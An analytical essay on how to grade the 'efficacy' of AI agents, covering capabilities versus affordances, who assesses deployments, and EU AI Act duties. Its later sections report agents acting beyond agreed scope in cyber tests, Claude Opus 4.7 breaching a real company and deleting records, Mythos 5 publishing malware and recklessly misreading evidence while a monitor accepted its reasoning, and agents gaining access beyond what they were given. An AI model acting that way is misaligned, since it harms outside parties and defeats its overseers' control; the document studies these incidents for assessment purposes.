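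Risk is also an imperfect measure of efficacy. The efficacy grade does not account for how sensitive data is, yet retrieving medical records was one of the riskiest clusters. The cryptocurrency agents could move money but averaged only 2.2 for risk. A risk score may reflect factors other than the agent's power to change its environment, such as how private the data is, how likely a mistake is, or, as with the backdoors, whether the request looks malicious.

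Claude also rated each call in isolation. If a fraud consisted of reading a customer list, writing a letter and sending it to a few thousand people, only the last step would look dangerous. Anthropic couldn't link its customers' separate requests into whole sessions, so the scores describe individual actions rather than agents. Long jobs count for more than short ones. An agent that edits 300 files contributes 300 times as many calls as one that makes a single bank transfer, and software engineering made up nearly half of the sample.

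The researchers could not tell whether the trades were real, and they suspect that many of the apparent data thefts were safety tests. If so, part of the risky and autonomous corner of the plot reflects people checking whether the model would misbehave. The plot could also be missing an unusual and dangerous deployment, because the researchers left out any cluster with too few calls or customers to protect privacy.

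Claude produced both ratings, which may itself create a relationship between them. If Claude gave actions higher risk scores just because they were unsupervised, the two dimensions would look more closely related than they are. Anthropic checked the ratings against internal data where it could, but it deliberately gave Claude no fixed criteria for each level and treats the scores as comparisons rather than precise measurements. All the agents also ran on Anthropic's models, so the pattern may differ for agents that run on other companies' models.

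### One change, several scores

The causal question is easier to answer, because a single change to an agent can clearly affect more than one score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give several examples. Access to outside knowledge can increase goal complexity because the agent can update its picture of the world. Better reasoning can increase both autonomy and goal complexity, and memory lets an agent pursue a goal for longer. They also write that tool use can "dramatically increase efficiency", by which they presumably mean efficacy.

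Stein separates the dimensions more sharply, attributing goal complexity to the model, its memory and the amount of text it can consider at once, but not to the agent's tools. Connecting an old customer-service agent to a payment system will not make it a good long-term planner if it forgets earlier steps. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's looser account seems closer to how agents work in practice, since a tool can provide memory. An agent that can write notes to a file and read them next week can pursue a longer plan than one that can't, and the same tool also increases its efficacy by letting it overwrite somebody else's file.

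Autonomy can also increase efficacy over time, because an agent that is free to open accounts or write software may obtain tools that nobody gave it. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new tool servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. This shows that agents can already help build tools. It isn't evidence that they acquire tools on their own initiative, because people still decided to build most of these servers, as far as anyone can tell.

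People's precautions push efficacy and autonomy scores in opposite directions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel advise against full autonomy unless, among other conditions, the system's efficacy is wholly contained. Some developers already take a milder form of this precaution. Staufer and colleagues found that four of the 30 agents ask for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. If every developer did this, the most powerful actions would be the least autonomous, and researchers would find a negative correlation between efficacy and autonomy caused by good practice rather than by the technology.

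The two effects could cancel out. In a well-heated house, the boiler burns more gas on cold days and the rooms stay at 20 degrees, so gas use and room temperature are uncorrelated even though the boiler heats the rooms. Similarly, more capable software might bring both more autonomy and more efficacy, while developers add approvals to the most powerful agents. Autonomy and efficacy could then be uncorrelated despite a strong causal connection, and a correlation would appear if competition led developers to drop the approvals.

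A change meant to affect one score in an agentic profile therefore calls for checking all four. A bank that gives its AI research assistant a browser to read the news may also enable it to fill in forms and do tasks that the bank never assessed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also see a case for regularly reappraising each deployment.

### What a proper test would need

A statistical test would need a sample of deployments chosen without regard to their scores, including dull, weak and closely supervised ones. The unit of analysis should be the deployment, since one model can have many profiles. With 100 deployments, the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.63 would shrink to roughly 0.50 to 0.74, which is narrow enough to be useful. Researchers would also need to report results by sector, since a correlation across all agents could come mostly from differences between sectors, such as chat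 assistants and cars.

Each score should come from separate evidence. Assessors could grade efficacy from an agent's permissions and connected systems, autonomy from its settings and logs, goal complexity from the plans it can complete, and generality from tests in different fields. Different people should grade each dimension without seeing the other scores, so that a good overall impression of an agent doesn't raise all its scores. Assessors would first have to settle the question about approvals, because otherwise one confirmation button could lower two scores and make them correlate by definition.

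Vague definitions could make efficacy look much more independent than it is by causing assessors to disagree. Random errors in the grades weaken the measured correlation, which equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. If half the variation in each score were noise, both reliabilities would be 0.5, and a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.4. A study that found a low correlation would therefore also have to show that its assessors agreed.

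An experiment is needed to show whether changing one dimension changes the others. Researchers could run four versions of the same booking agent, varying whether it has permission to change bookings and whether a person must approve each step. Independent assessors would score every version on all four dimensions. If the permission raised only efficacy and the approval rule lowered only autonomy, a developer could adjust efficacy or autonomy without changing the other, at least for that agent.

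## Can efficacy be separated from the capability of the underlying model?

A company can replace the model inside an agent without changing the agent's tools, logins or approval rules. It isn't obvious whether a more skilful model would raise the agent's efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that efficacy depends partly on an agent's capabilities within its environment, which implies that it should. But they grade AlphaGo's efficacy by what the rules of Go let it change, not by how well it plays. By that standard, a more skilful model should make no difference.

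The conflict arises because "capabilities" can mean what a model could do with suitable means or what a particular deployment lets it do. If assessors separate these meanings, efficacy is distinct from the model's capability but still depends heavily on it.

### From capability to effect

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separates the two meanings. It starts from an AI system's effects on the world and works backwards to their causes. The effects come from the system's behaviour, which comes from its affordances, capabilities and propensities (its tendencies to do one thing rather than another). Further back are the system's training and the decisions of the people who build, deploy and regulate it.

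They use three terms for capability:

- **Absolute capabilities** are everything the system could do if it had any affordances one cares to imagine.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do right now with the affordances it has.
- **Reachable capabilities** also include what it could do with affordances that it could obtain from its current position.

For example, a chat model that is still in storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation but not the contextual capability. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate reachable capabilities with GPT-4, which may fail to add two six-digit numbers by itself but could find an online calculator if it can browse the web.

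Some notation makes the relationship clearer. Let $K$ be the set of behaviours in a system's absolute capabilities, $A$ its affordances, and $R(b)$ the affordances that a behaviour $b$ requires. Its contextual capabilities are then

$$K(A) = \{\, b \in K : R(b) \subseteq A \,\}.$$

Some behaviours bring new affordances. If $g(b)$ is the set of affordances that $b$ brings, the system can start from $A_0 = A$ and extend its affordances step by step:

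$$A_{n+1} = A_n \cup \bigcup_{b \in K(A_n)} g(b).$$

When a further step adds nothing, the behaviours available at that point are the reachable capabilities.

Suppose an office agent has an email account but no access to the payroll system. If its model can write a convincing request to the IT department, the agent may obtain a payroll login, which would let it change salaries. An agent with the same email account but a model that writes clumsy requests never gets the login. Two agents that start with identical affordances can therefore have very different ones within days.

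Efficacy comes after capabilities and affordances in this chain, and before behaviour. An agent's potential impact depends on its contextual and reachable capabilities and on how much their effects would matter in its deployment. Its realized impact comes at the end of the chain. Propensities affect only whether an agent uses its power, so they don't count toward a worst-case grade.

Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities and affordances "orthogonal" because a developer can change one without changing the other. For example, connecting a model to the internet increases what it can do today but not what it could do with the best possible means.

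The scaffold complicates this division. Sharkey and colleagues treat prompts and databases as parts of the system that can change its absolute capabilities. In their example, a model that can't attack computer networks may gain that ability if its instructions include documentation for attack software. But they also list scaffolding as one of the things that determine affordances. Both classifications can be right, since a scaffold may contain a manual, which adds skill, and an email tool, which adds access, so an assessor would have to classify each part of the scaffold separately.

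### Two vocabularies for one agent

Apollo researchers later based a set of policy recommendations on affordances. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to prevent people from losing the ability to effectively direct or stop an AI system. It describes an approach based on capabilities as ideal but not yet practical, because researchers disagree about which capabilities would lead to a loss of control, what smaller skills make them up, and how much of each would be dangerous.

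Stix and colleagues therefore focus on the deployment context, the affordances and the permissions, meaning the actions an agent is authorised to take. An agent may be able to open a social media site but lack permission to post there, or have permission to post but no access to the site. They advise developers to grant an affordance only if the task requires it, and to consider every action it could enable. For example, an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage their credentials could give itself more computing resources or greater privileges.

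This advice still depends on capability, because the actions that an affordance enables vary with the model. With an email account, a weak model might send customers a garbled newsletter, while a strong one might impersonate the finance director. Stix and colleagues accept that restrictions make agents less useful, and that more advanced systems may find ways around them or persuade people to lift them.

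*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) draws the line between capabilities and affordances differently from Apollo. Its Agentic Risk and Capability framework defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out autonomously with the tools and resources it has, such as running code, making payments and publishing official statements. Affordances are whatever makes those actions possible, including the tools, the instructions, the access controls and the language model itself. In Apollo's vocabulary, the model is the main source of capability.

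Khoo and colleagues list actions instead of tools for practical reasons. Several search tools do the same job, while a single connection to the code-hosting site GitHub allows many different actions. Rules for each tool would soon be out of date. A list of actions is also easier for non-specialists to understand, and an organisation can attach risks and safeguards to each entry.

A hypothetical school agent shows how the two vocabularies differ. The agent can set the heating between 17 and 21 degrees and send emails to parents. Its efficacy grade is E.3, for constrained control of a physical environment. The table shows what happens if the school makes one change at a time.

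| Change | Apollo's vocabulary | Singapore's vocabulary | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a stronger model | Absolute capabilities grow; affordances stay the same | An affordance improves; the listed actions stay largely the same | Probably still E.3 |
| Disconnect the heating | Affordances shrink; absolute capabilities stay the same | The agent loses a capability | Falls to E.2 |
| Remove the temperature limits | Affordances grow; absolute capabilities stay the same | Access controls loosen; the listed actions stay the same | Could rise to E.4, since frozen pipes would cause lasting damage |

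If a supplier told the school that an update had made the agent "more capable", the school would need to ask whether that meant a cleverer model with the same controls or the same model with more controls. Singapore's "capability" is closer to efficacy, because it depends on what the agent can do as deployed. But a list of actions doesn't record how large each action can be, so it wouldn't distinguish a heating system with temperature limits from one without.

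### One network, three models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a test that varied almost nothing but the model. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

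Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, with a twelfth lost to an unrelated technical fault. However, a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

The comparison is informative only if the three models had the same access. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a single starting position for the models, with a network connection but no login. Neither article mentions a different starting position for Sol, so the access was apparently the same.

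A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, much like an intruder who already has a foothold. If Sol had the same extra access, then access was not enough without the skill to use it. The test can't show whether the Astra models would have succeeded without the error. According to Thesis9, the next version will test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold. Running a weaker and a stronger model from each would show how much skill can make up for missing access.

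The institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more text to work with or different prompting. It switched off all three models' cyber safeguards and had no security team responding to the attacks, so the runs measure capability rather than what would happen in ordinary use.

An assessor who looked only at access would give all three models the same efficacy grade, just as AlphaGo and a bad Go program would both get E.1. Skill can be ignored when grading efficacy in a sealed game like Go, because winning doesn't give a program any new moves. But in a network, an agent can use skill to gain new affordances, since taking over one computer can open a way to the next. The grade of an agent that can extend its own access should therefore take into account the capabilities it can reach.

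### One model, many systems

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, studied how much an agent's performance depends on the rest of the system. They gave agents four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. The agents could use published specialist models, but they had to find the right one and write the code to run it. The researchers varied five settings:

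- **Information:** four levels, from nothing beyond the task to a full recipe for it.
- **Reasoning:** three levels, from none to reasoning that stays available in later steps.
- **Verification:** four levels of how firmly the prompt told the agent to check its answer.
- **Time:** 5, 10 or 20 minutes.
- **Model:** three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5.

The researchers ran each of the 432 combinations five times on every task, for 8,640 runs in total. This let them compare changes to the system with the model held fixed, and compare models within the same system.

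On three tasks, a specialist model performed better than the general-purpose model could alone. For these, Wiedmann and colleagues measured how much of the gap the agent closed. If $S$ is the agent's score, $B$ the general model's score by itself and $R$ the specialist's score, then

$$G = \frac{S-B}{R-B}.$$

On RNA folding, the general model scored 0 and the specialist 0.735. The agents averaged 0.628, so they closed about 85% of the gap.

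To compare the settings, the researchers took the difference between the best and worst average $G$ across a setting's levels and divided it by the typical spread between repeated runs.

| Setting | Classifying DNA | Estimating galaxy redshift | Folding RNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Time | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Averaged over the three tasks, information had more than twice the effect of the model and about eight times the effect of time. These ratios depend on the ranges the researchers chose. A full recipe helps a lot, 20 minutes is not much longer than 5, and the three models came from one family. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, time had the largest effect. The Zero Energy result also shows that the choice of model can have a very large effect when the task is hard and there is no recipe.

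The scores measure performance rather than efficacy. All the agents worked in the same isolated computing environment with the same basic tools, and better predictions about RNA didn't increase what they could affect. But the study shows that a model's benchmark score is a weak basis for judging what an agent can do with its access, since good instructions could make a mediocre model perform much better. A single trial is also weak evidence, because about 54% of the variation among serious attempts was between repeated runs of the same configuration.

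Access to another tool can even make an agent worse. On the fourth task, an astronomy quiz, the general-purpose model answered about 97% of the questions correctly by itself, while the specialist answered only 67% correctly. The agents still used the specialist in 99.8% of runs, and their average score was about 69%.

Companies also sell the same model with different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Both have the same absolute capabilities, but an ordinary customer can't get the same help from Fable as an approved laboratory can from Mythos.

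OpenAI's *path to astra* describes a similar arrangement, in which Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. In tests designed to get around the safeguards, Astra, the more capable model, refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

In Sharkey and colleagues' chain, a trained habit of refusing is a propensity, while an external filter limits affordances. A worst-case efficacy grade should be higher for a filter that reliably blocks an action than for a habit of refusing it, since 8.5% of the disallowed requests still got past Astra's refusals. Refusals may also be less dependable in a new deployment. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports Booz Allen's conclusion that how well guardrails work depends on context and configuration.

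### Do skill and access add up?

If skill and access simply added up, a better model would increase an agent's impact by the same amount whatever the agent could reach. A standard way to check this is to compare four cases. Let $y_{11}$ be the success rate with both skill and access, $y_{10}$ with skill alone, $y_{01}$ with access alone and $y_{00}$ with neither. The interaction is

$$I = y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}.$$

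The interaction between skill and access is zero if their effects add. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate with network access was 1 and Sol's was 0. The institute didn't test the models without network access, but neither could have broken in without it, so both rates would be 0. The interaction is $1-0-0+0=1$, so the whole effect came from having skill and access together.

The calculator example gives the opposite result. A model that can add large numbers succeeds with or without a calculator, while a model that can't add them succeeds only with one. The interaction is $1-1-1+0=-1$, because either factor can replace the other. Access can therefore make skill more valuable in one task and unnecessary in another, so no fixed formula for adding a capability score to an affordance score works for every agent.

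When Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents more time, those using the largest Qwen model finished more runs and closed more of the gap. Those using the two smaller models also finished more runs, but their average result got worse. The researchers suggest that the weaker models may have used the extra minutes to continue an unproductive approach until they had something to submit.

Skilled models can also use their access in ways nobody planned. In 2026, the AI Security Institute reviewed 122 runs of cybersecurity tests and found 19 actions beyond the agreed scope in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The difference could reflect skill, propensity or the particular tests each model took.

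In OpenAI's account of the same incident, the agents' affordances differed from their permissions. They were authorised to attack only the simulated networks, but they also had open internet access and no explicit instructions on how they could use it. An assessor who graded them by their assigned task would have chosen the "simulated" column of the efficacy matrix, where the highest possible grade is E.3, even though their actual environment included other people's systems.

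An assessor can start with what an agent's tools and logins allow, because that is relatively easy to check, and then test what the agent as a whole can do with them. A change to the model, tools or logins calls for a new assessment. Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to review any decision that expands an AI system's affordances, but a model upgrade can increase efficacy just as much without adding any permissions. A company that had safely connected Sol to its internal network would need to reconsider that connection before replacing Sol with Astra.

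## Who decides how much an agent can affect, and who should assess it?

A company that connects a model to its network decides only part of what the agent can affect. Another company trained the model, a third may have written the scaffold, and the owners of the systems the agent reaches set their own limits. Efficacy is therefore a property of a deployment, meaning a model together with its tools, permissions, users and connected systems. In its study of tool calls, Anthropic similarly treats autonomy as the joint product of the model, the user and the software around them.

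This makes assessment awkward, because the people who know what a model can do are rarely the people who know what it can reach.

### One model in three deployments

Suppose a furniture company uses one model in three ways. Staff ask it questions in a chat window, where it has no tools. An office assistant built on the model reads and sends their email and edits shared files. A payments agent, also built on it, reads suppliers' invoices and pays them from the company's bank account, up to £20,000 at a time, without asking anyone.

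The chat deployment gets E.2, like ChatGPT-3.5, and the office assistant gets E.3, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. The payments agent is harder to place because the efficacy matrix has no column for direct action on money. But the company may never recover a transfer to a fraudster, so an assessor who judged by persistence and reversibility would have good reason to choose E.4. The grade would then rise by two levels across the three deployments, even though the model has the same skills in each.

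Five parties help determine the payments agent's grade:

| Party | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's skills and trained refusals | How well the model spots a forged invoice |
| Maker of the scaffold | The available tools and the control loop | Whether the agent can also change a supplier's bank details |
| Deploying organisation | Logins, limits and the number of copies running | The £20,000 limit |
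| User | Tasks, and any settings left to the user | A bookkeeper switches off the confirmation messages |
| Owner of the connected system | What the system accepts from the agent's login | The bank delays the first payment to a new supplier |

One company can fill several of these roles. In the chat deployment, the developer often writes the scaffold too, and there is no connected system.

Where several parties set limits, the strictest one applies. The largest single payment the agent can make is

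$$L = \min(L_{\text{scaffold}},\ L_{\text{company}},\ L_{\text{bank}}).$$

If the scaffold has no limit, the company allows £20,000 and the bank allows £5,000, the largest payment the agent can make is £5,000. If the bank then raises its limit to £50,000 for all business customers, the agent's maximum rises to £20,000, although nobody at the furniture company has changed anything.

Users also change deployments as they grow used to them. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Removing approvals increases the agent's autonomy, and it also increases the agent's efficacy if the assessor counts approval as mediation.

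### What each party can see

A model's developer may see only the requests that reach the model. Anthropic cannot link its customers' requests into sessions and sees little of the systems they build around its models, so an agent that looks unsupervised may have a person who checks its work later. Claude's ratings suggested that 73% of tool calls had a person involved in some way, but Claude sometimes found involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

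If the furniture company's payments agent ran on Claude, Anthropic might see an instruction to pay £18,000 but wouldn't necessarily know whether the account was real or whether the bank would refuse the payment. Anthropic can follow Claude Code from start to finish because it is Anthropic's own product. A developer is therefore much better placed to assess an agent it runs itself than one a customer built.

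A similar problem arises between the maker of the scaffold and the deploying organisation. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on HubSpot's Breeze as a joint product of HubSpot and the business that configures it. HubSpot can't anticipate every setting where customers will use the agent, and customers can't inspect the model's behaviour. Breeze also selects the model automatically from OpenAI's range. A customer could therefore know all of its agent's permissions without knowing how skilfully the agent can use them.

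Users see the conversation but may not realise what actions a request will trigger. Staufer and colleagues raise this concern about ChatGPT Agent, which can answer a question and act on a website from the same chat window.

The owner of a connected system can see the requests it receives, but not always who sent them. A bank, for example, can't set a separate limit for an agent if it can't distinguish the agent from a human bookkeeper. In the AI Agent Index, 21 of the 30 agents have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Only seven publish stable technical identifiers that a website can check, and six explicitly use identifiers that resemble those of an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent is the only one that signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from.

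Reid and colleagues describe how control changes as agents cross organisational boundaries. An organisation can govern every agent in its internal system. On a shared platform, it needs rules that the other organisations have agreed to, and on the open internet, it depends on public infrastructure that it doesn't control. They wrote about systems of several agents, but the point applies to a single agent too. The furniture company can list everything its agent can do to its own files, but it has to ask the bank what the agent can do there.

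### What developers disclose

An organisation that deploys an agent must rely largely on other companies for information about what the agent's model can do. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of information about safety, evaluation and social impact for each of the 30 agents, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items.

| Type of agent | Missing items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business agents | 69 of 104 | 66% |
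| Browser agents | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat agents | 42 of 96 | 44% |

The gaps are largest for business agents, where the customer typically does much of the configuration and so most needs the information. The companies that make these agents tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside firm tested Breeze's defences against intruders, but it doesn't publish the methods or results.

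A system card is a document in which a developer reports a system's tests and risks. Only four of the 30 agents had their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other cards described the underlying model, so they contained little information about what that model could do with a particular set of tools. Staufer and colleagues found no information about testing by outsiders for 23 of the agents.

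A company may have run the tests without publishing the results. The index covers public information up to the end of 2025, and a large customer may learn more under a contract. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four gave substantive replies. Buyers who can't negotiate for more information would have had to assess most of these agents with very little evidence.

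Fuller system cards would help people assess the model's skills, but no developer could include the furniture company's £20,000 limit in one. Staufer and colleagues therefore want evaluations to cover the tools in use, and they warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers and regulators.

### Who should assess the deployment?

Sharkey and colleagues want an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances. They list deployment audits as one of five types, alongside system evaluations and audits of security, training design and governance. They also want auditing to be proportional to a system's capabilities and affordances, so a new calendar tool would need less scrutiny than a new bank login.

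Auditing a proposal happens before any harm, but it works only if somebody recognises that the change would expand the agent's affordances. When the bank raised its limit for all business customers, it had no reason to think about the furniture company's agent.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead see a case for regularly reassessing each deployment. This would eventually catch the bank's change, but they don't propose an interval or say who should do the assessing. If the company reviewed its agent every six months, a change made at a random time would go unnoticed for three months on average. Regular reviews therefore work best as a backup to audits of proposed changes.

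The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If the Act classes a system as high-risk, the provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. This check is called a conformity assessment. *Obligations of providers and deployers* also lists duties to keep logs and correct faults.

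The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign competent people to oversee the system, follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system.

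These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems that the Act lists by area of use, such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by EU product law, such as those in medical devices and machinery.

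The Act's division of duties suits what each party knows, because the provider has to explain the system and the deployer has to report what happens in use. It is less suited to scoring efficacy. The provider assesses the system before it goes on sale, when it can't know every login and limit that customers will choose. The high-risk categories also depend on what a system is for, rather than how much it can change. An agent that pays furniture suppliers doesn't obviously belong to any of the areas above, while a tool that only ranks job applicants does. Treating the tool as the higher risk is defensible, since a biased ranking can keep people out of jobs, but the agent has greater efficacy.

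Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. If the furniture company started using its office assistant to rank job applicants, it would probably take on the provider's duties.

Under the July 2026 amendment, the original provider must then give the new one technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. The furniture company would then have to assess the assistant without its supplier's help. It would be more sensible for the company to use a different product, and the exception may be meant to encourage that.

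Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the suppliers of its models, tools and components on what information and technical access they will give. Free and open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. A company could therefore build a high-risk agent around a free and open-source connector whose maker is not required to give it that information or access.

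For most agents, the deploying organisation is the best choice to be responsible for the efficacy score, because it can usually list the agent's logins, limits and backups. It would need evidence from the developer about the model's skills, from the scaffold's maker about the tools, and from the owners of connected systems about what those systems accept.

One objection is that a deploying organisation may benefit from a low score. An outsider should therefore check any agent that could do serious harm. Another objection is that a small business may have no one able to do the assessment. The maker of the scaffold could help by publishing the highest grade any customer could reach with its product and showing which settings lower it. The furniture company could then start from that grade and justify each reduction.

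### When does an altered agent need a new profile?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when one agent becomes a different agent, and they note that software licensing raises the same difficulty. An assessor can leave that question open and decide only whether the old score is still reliable. If the furniture company gives its payments agent a new name and a friendlier tone, staff may think of it as a new agent, but the old score still applies because the agent can pay the same people the same amounts. If the bank raises the agent's limit, the old score may no longer be reliable, even though the agent looks the same, because it can now do more.

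The AI Act's test for a "substantial modification" is a useful starting point. Article 3 defines it as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or modifies its intended purpose. The same idea would let an assessor approve a range of limits in advance. The company could assess its agent at a limit of £20,000, start it at £2,000 and raise the limit later without a new assessment. Approving a new model in advance is harder, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

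The definition also has a gap for this purpose. It refers to changes to the AI system, and on a plain reading a new limit at the bank isn't one. A rule for efficacy would have to cover connected systems as well:

| Change | Who is likely to know first | New efficacy assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | Developer or maker of the scaffold | Yes, because it may do more with the same access |
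| New tool or login | Deploying organisation | Yes, unless the last assessment allowed for it |
| Higher limit at the bank | The bank | Yes, if the old limit was the one that applied |
| Many more users | Deploying organisation | Yes, at least of the scale of possible harm |
| New name or tone | Deploying organisation | No |

The deploying organisation may be the last to hear of a new model or a higher bank limit, so its contracts should require suppliers to tell it about such changes before they take effect.

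### Test environments that were open to the internet

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had misjudged some of its own test environments. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve secret text. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environments, which an outside company called Irregular provided, were connected to the internet. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident. Across seven runs in all, its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

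Claude Opus 4.7 was meant to act in a simulation, but it attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A score based on the intended environment would have been wrong, because an agent with intermediate control of a simulation gets only E.2. The model did the damage with no human intermediary, and nobody could simply reset the company's database. By those criteria, the same level of control should get E.4.

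Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the environments were closed, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between them. Checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped them find the error sooner. Anthropic also acknowledges that a test containing only fictional scenarios can look low-risk. It had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. It considers this safe only if the test is properly contained, so the mistake about the environment also undermined that decision.

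The models were no better at assessing whether they were acting on real systems or in an exercise. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from that run by itself, and they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

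Anthropic then misjudged the models. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. In September it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had relied too heavily on their statements about what they believed. When Anthropic tested a new monitoring system on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

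The owners of the affected systems didn't correct the mistake either. Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations by its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examine the transcripts and interview staff, who may share confidential information. Most outside assessors would need similar access to find an error of this kind.

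In another such incident, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its own test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An assessor could have learned about that connection by reading the test plan. In the tests with Irregular, the plan was wrong about internet access, so an assessor would have had to try the connection.

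A simple connection test would have shown that Opus 4.7's environment had direct internet access. It would not have been enough for Mythos 5, which got online with credentials it found during the exercise. An assessor would also have had to search the environment for logins and try each one. The furniture company could test its payments agent the same way, by attempting a payment of £20,001 to an account the company owns and then checking whether the agent can find a login with a higher limit.

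## Can empowerment measure efficacy?

The levels in the efficacy matrix depend on words such as "minor" and "substantial", which two assessors may read differently. Empowerment would replace those words with a number that measures how far an agent's choice of action can determine what happens next. This captures part of efficacy but ignores stakes, and the version that researchers can estimate for language-model agents also depends on the model's skill.

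### Control in bits

The calculation starts with mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Its unit is the bit, which is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If $A$ is the agent's action and $S$ is what the agent later observes, then

$$I(A;S) = H(A) - H(A\mid S).$$

Here $H(A)$ is an onlooker's uncertainty about the action before seeing the result, and $H(A\mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. For options with probabilities $p_i$, the uncertainty is $-\sum p_i \log_2 p_i$.

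Mutual information depends on the agent's habits. If an agent always presses the same button, the onlooker has nothing to learn, so the mutual information is zero however many other buttons there are. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could produce. Engineers use it to work out how much information a telephone line can carry. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), applied it to agents and defined empowerment as

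$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S),$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability of choosing each action.

Suppose an agent has four buttons, and each one reliably opens a different door. Mutual information is highest if the agent presses all four equally often. The onlooker then starts with $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of uncertainty about which button was pressed and has none left after seeing which door is open, so the agent's empowerment is 2 bits.

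Unreliable results lower the figure. Suppose a lamp has a faulty switch, so that 10% of the time "on" turns it off and "off" turns it on. If the agent chooses the two equally often, the onlooker starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After seeing the lamp, the onlooker is still only 90% sure which the agent chose, so

$$\mathfrak{E} = 1 - \left(-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9\right) \approx 1 - 0.47 = 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

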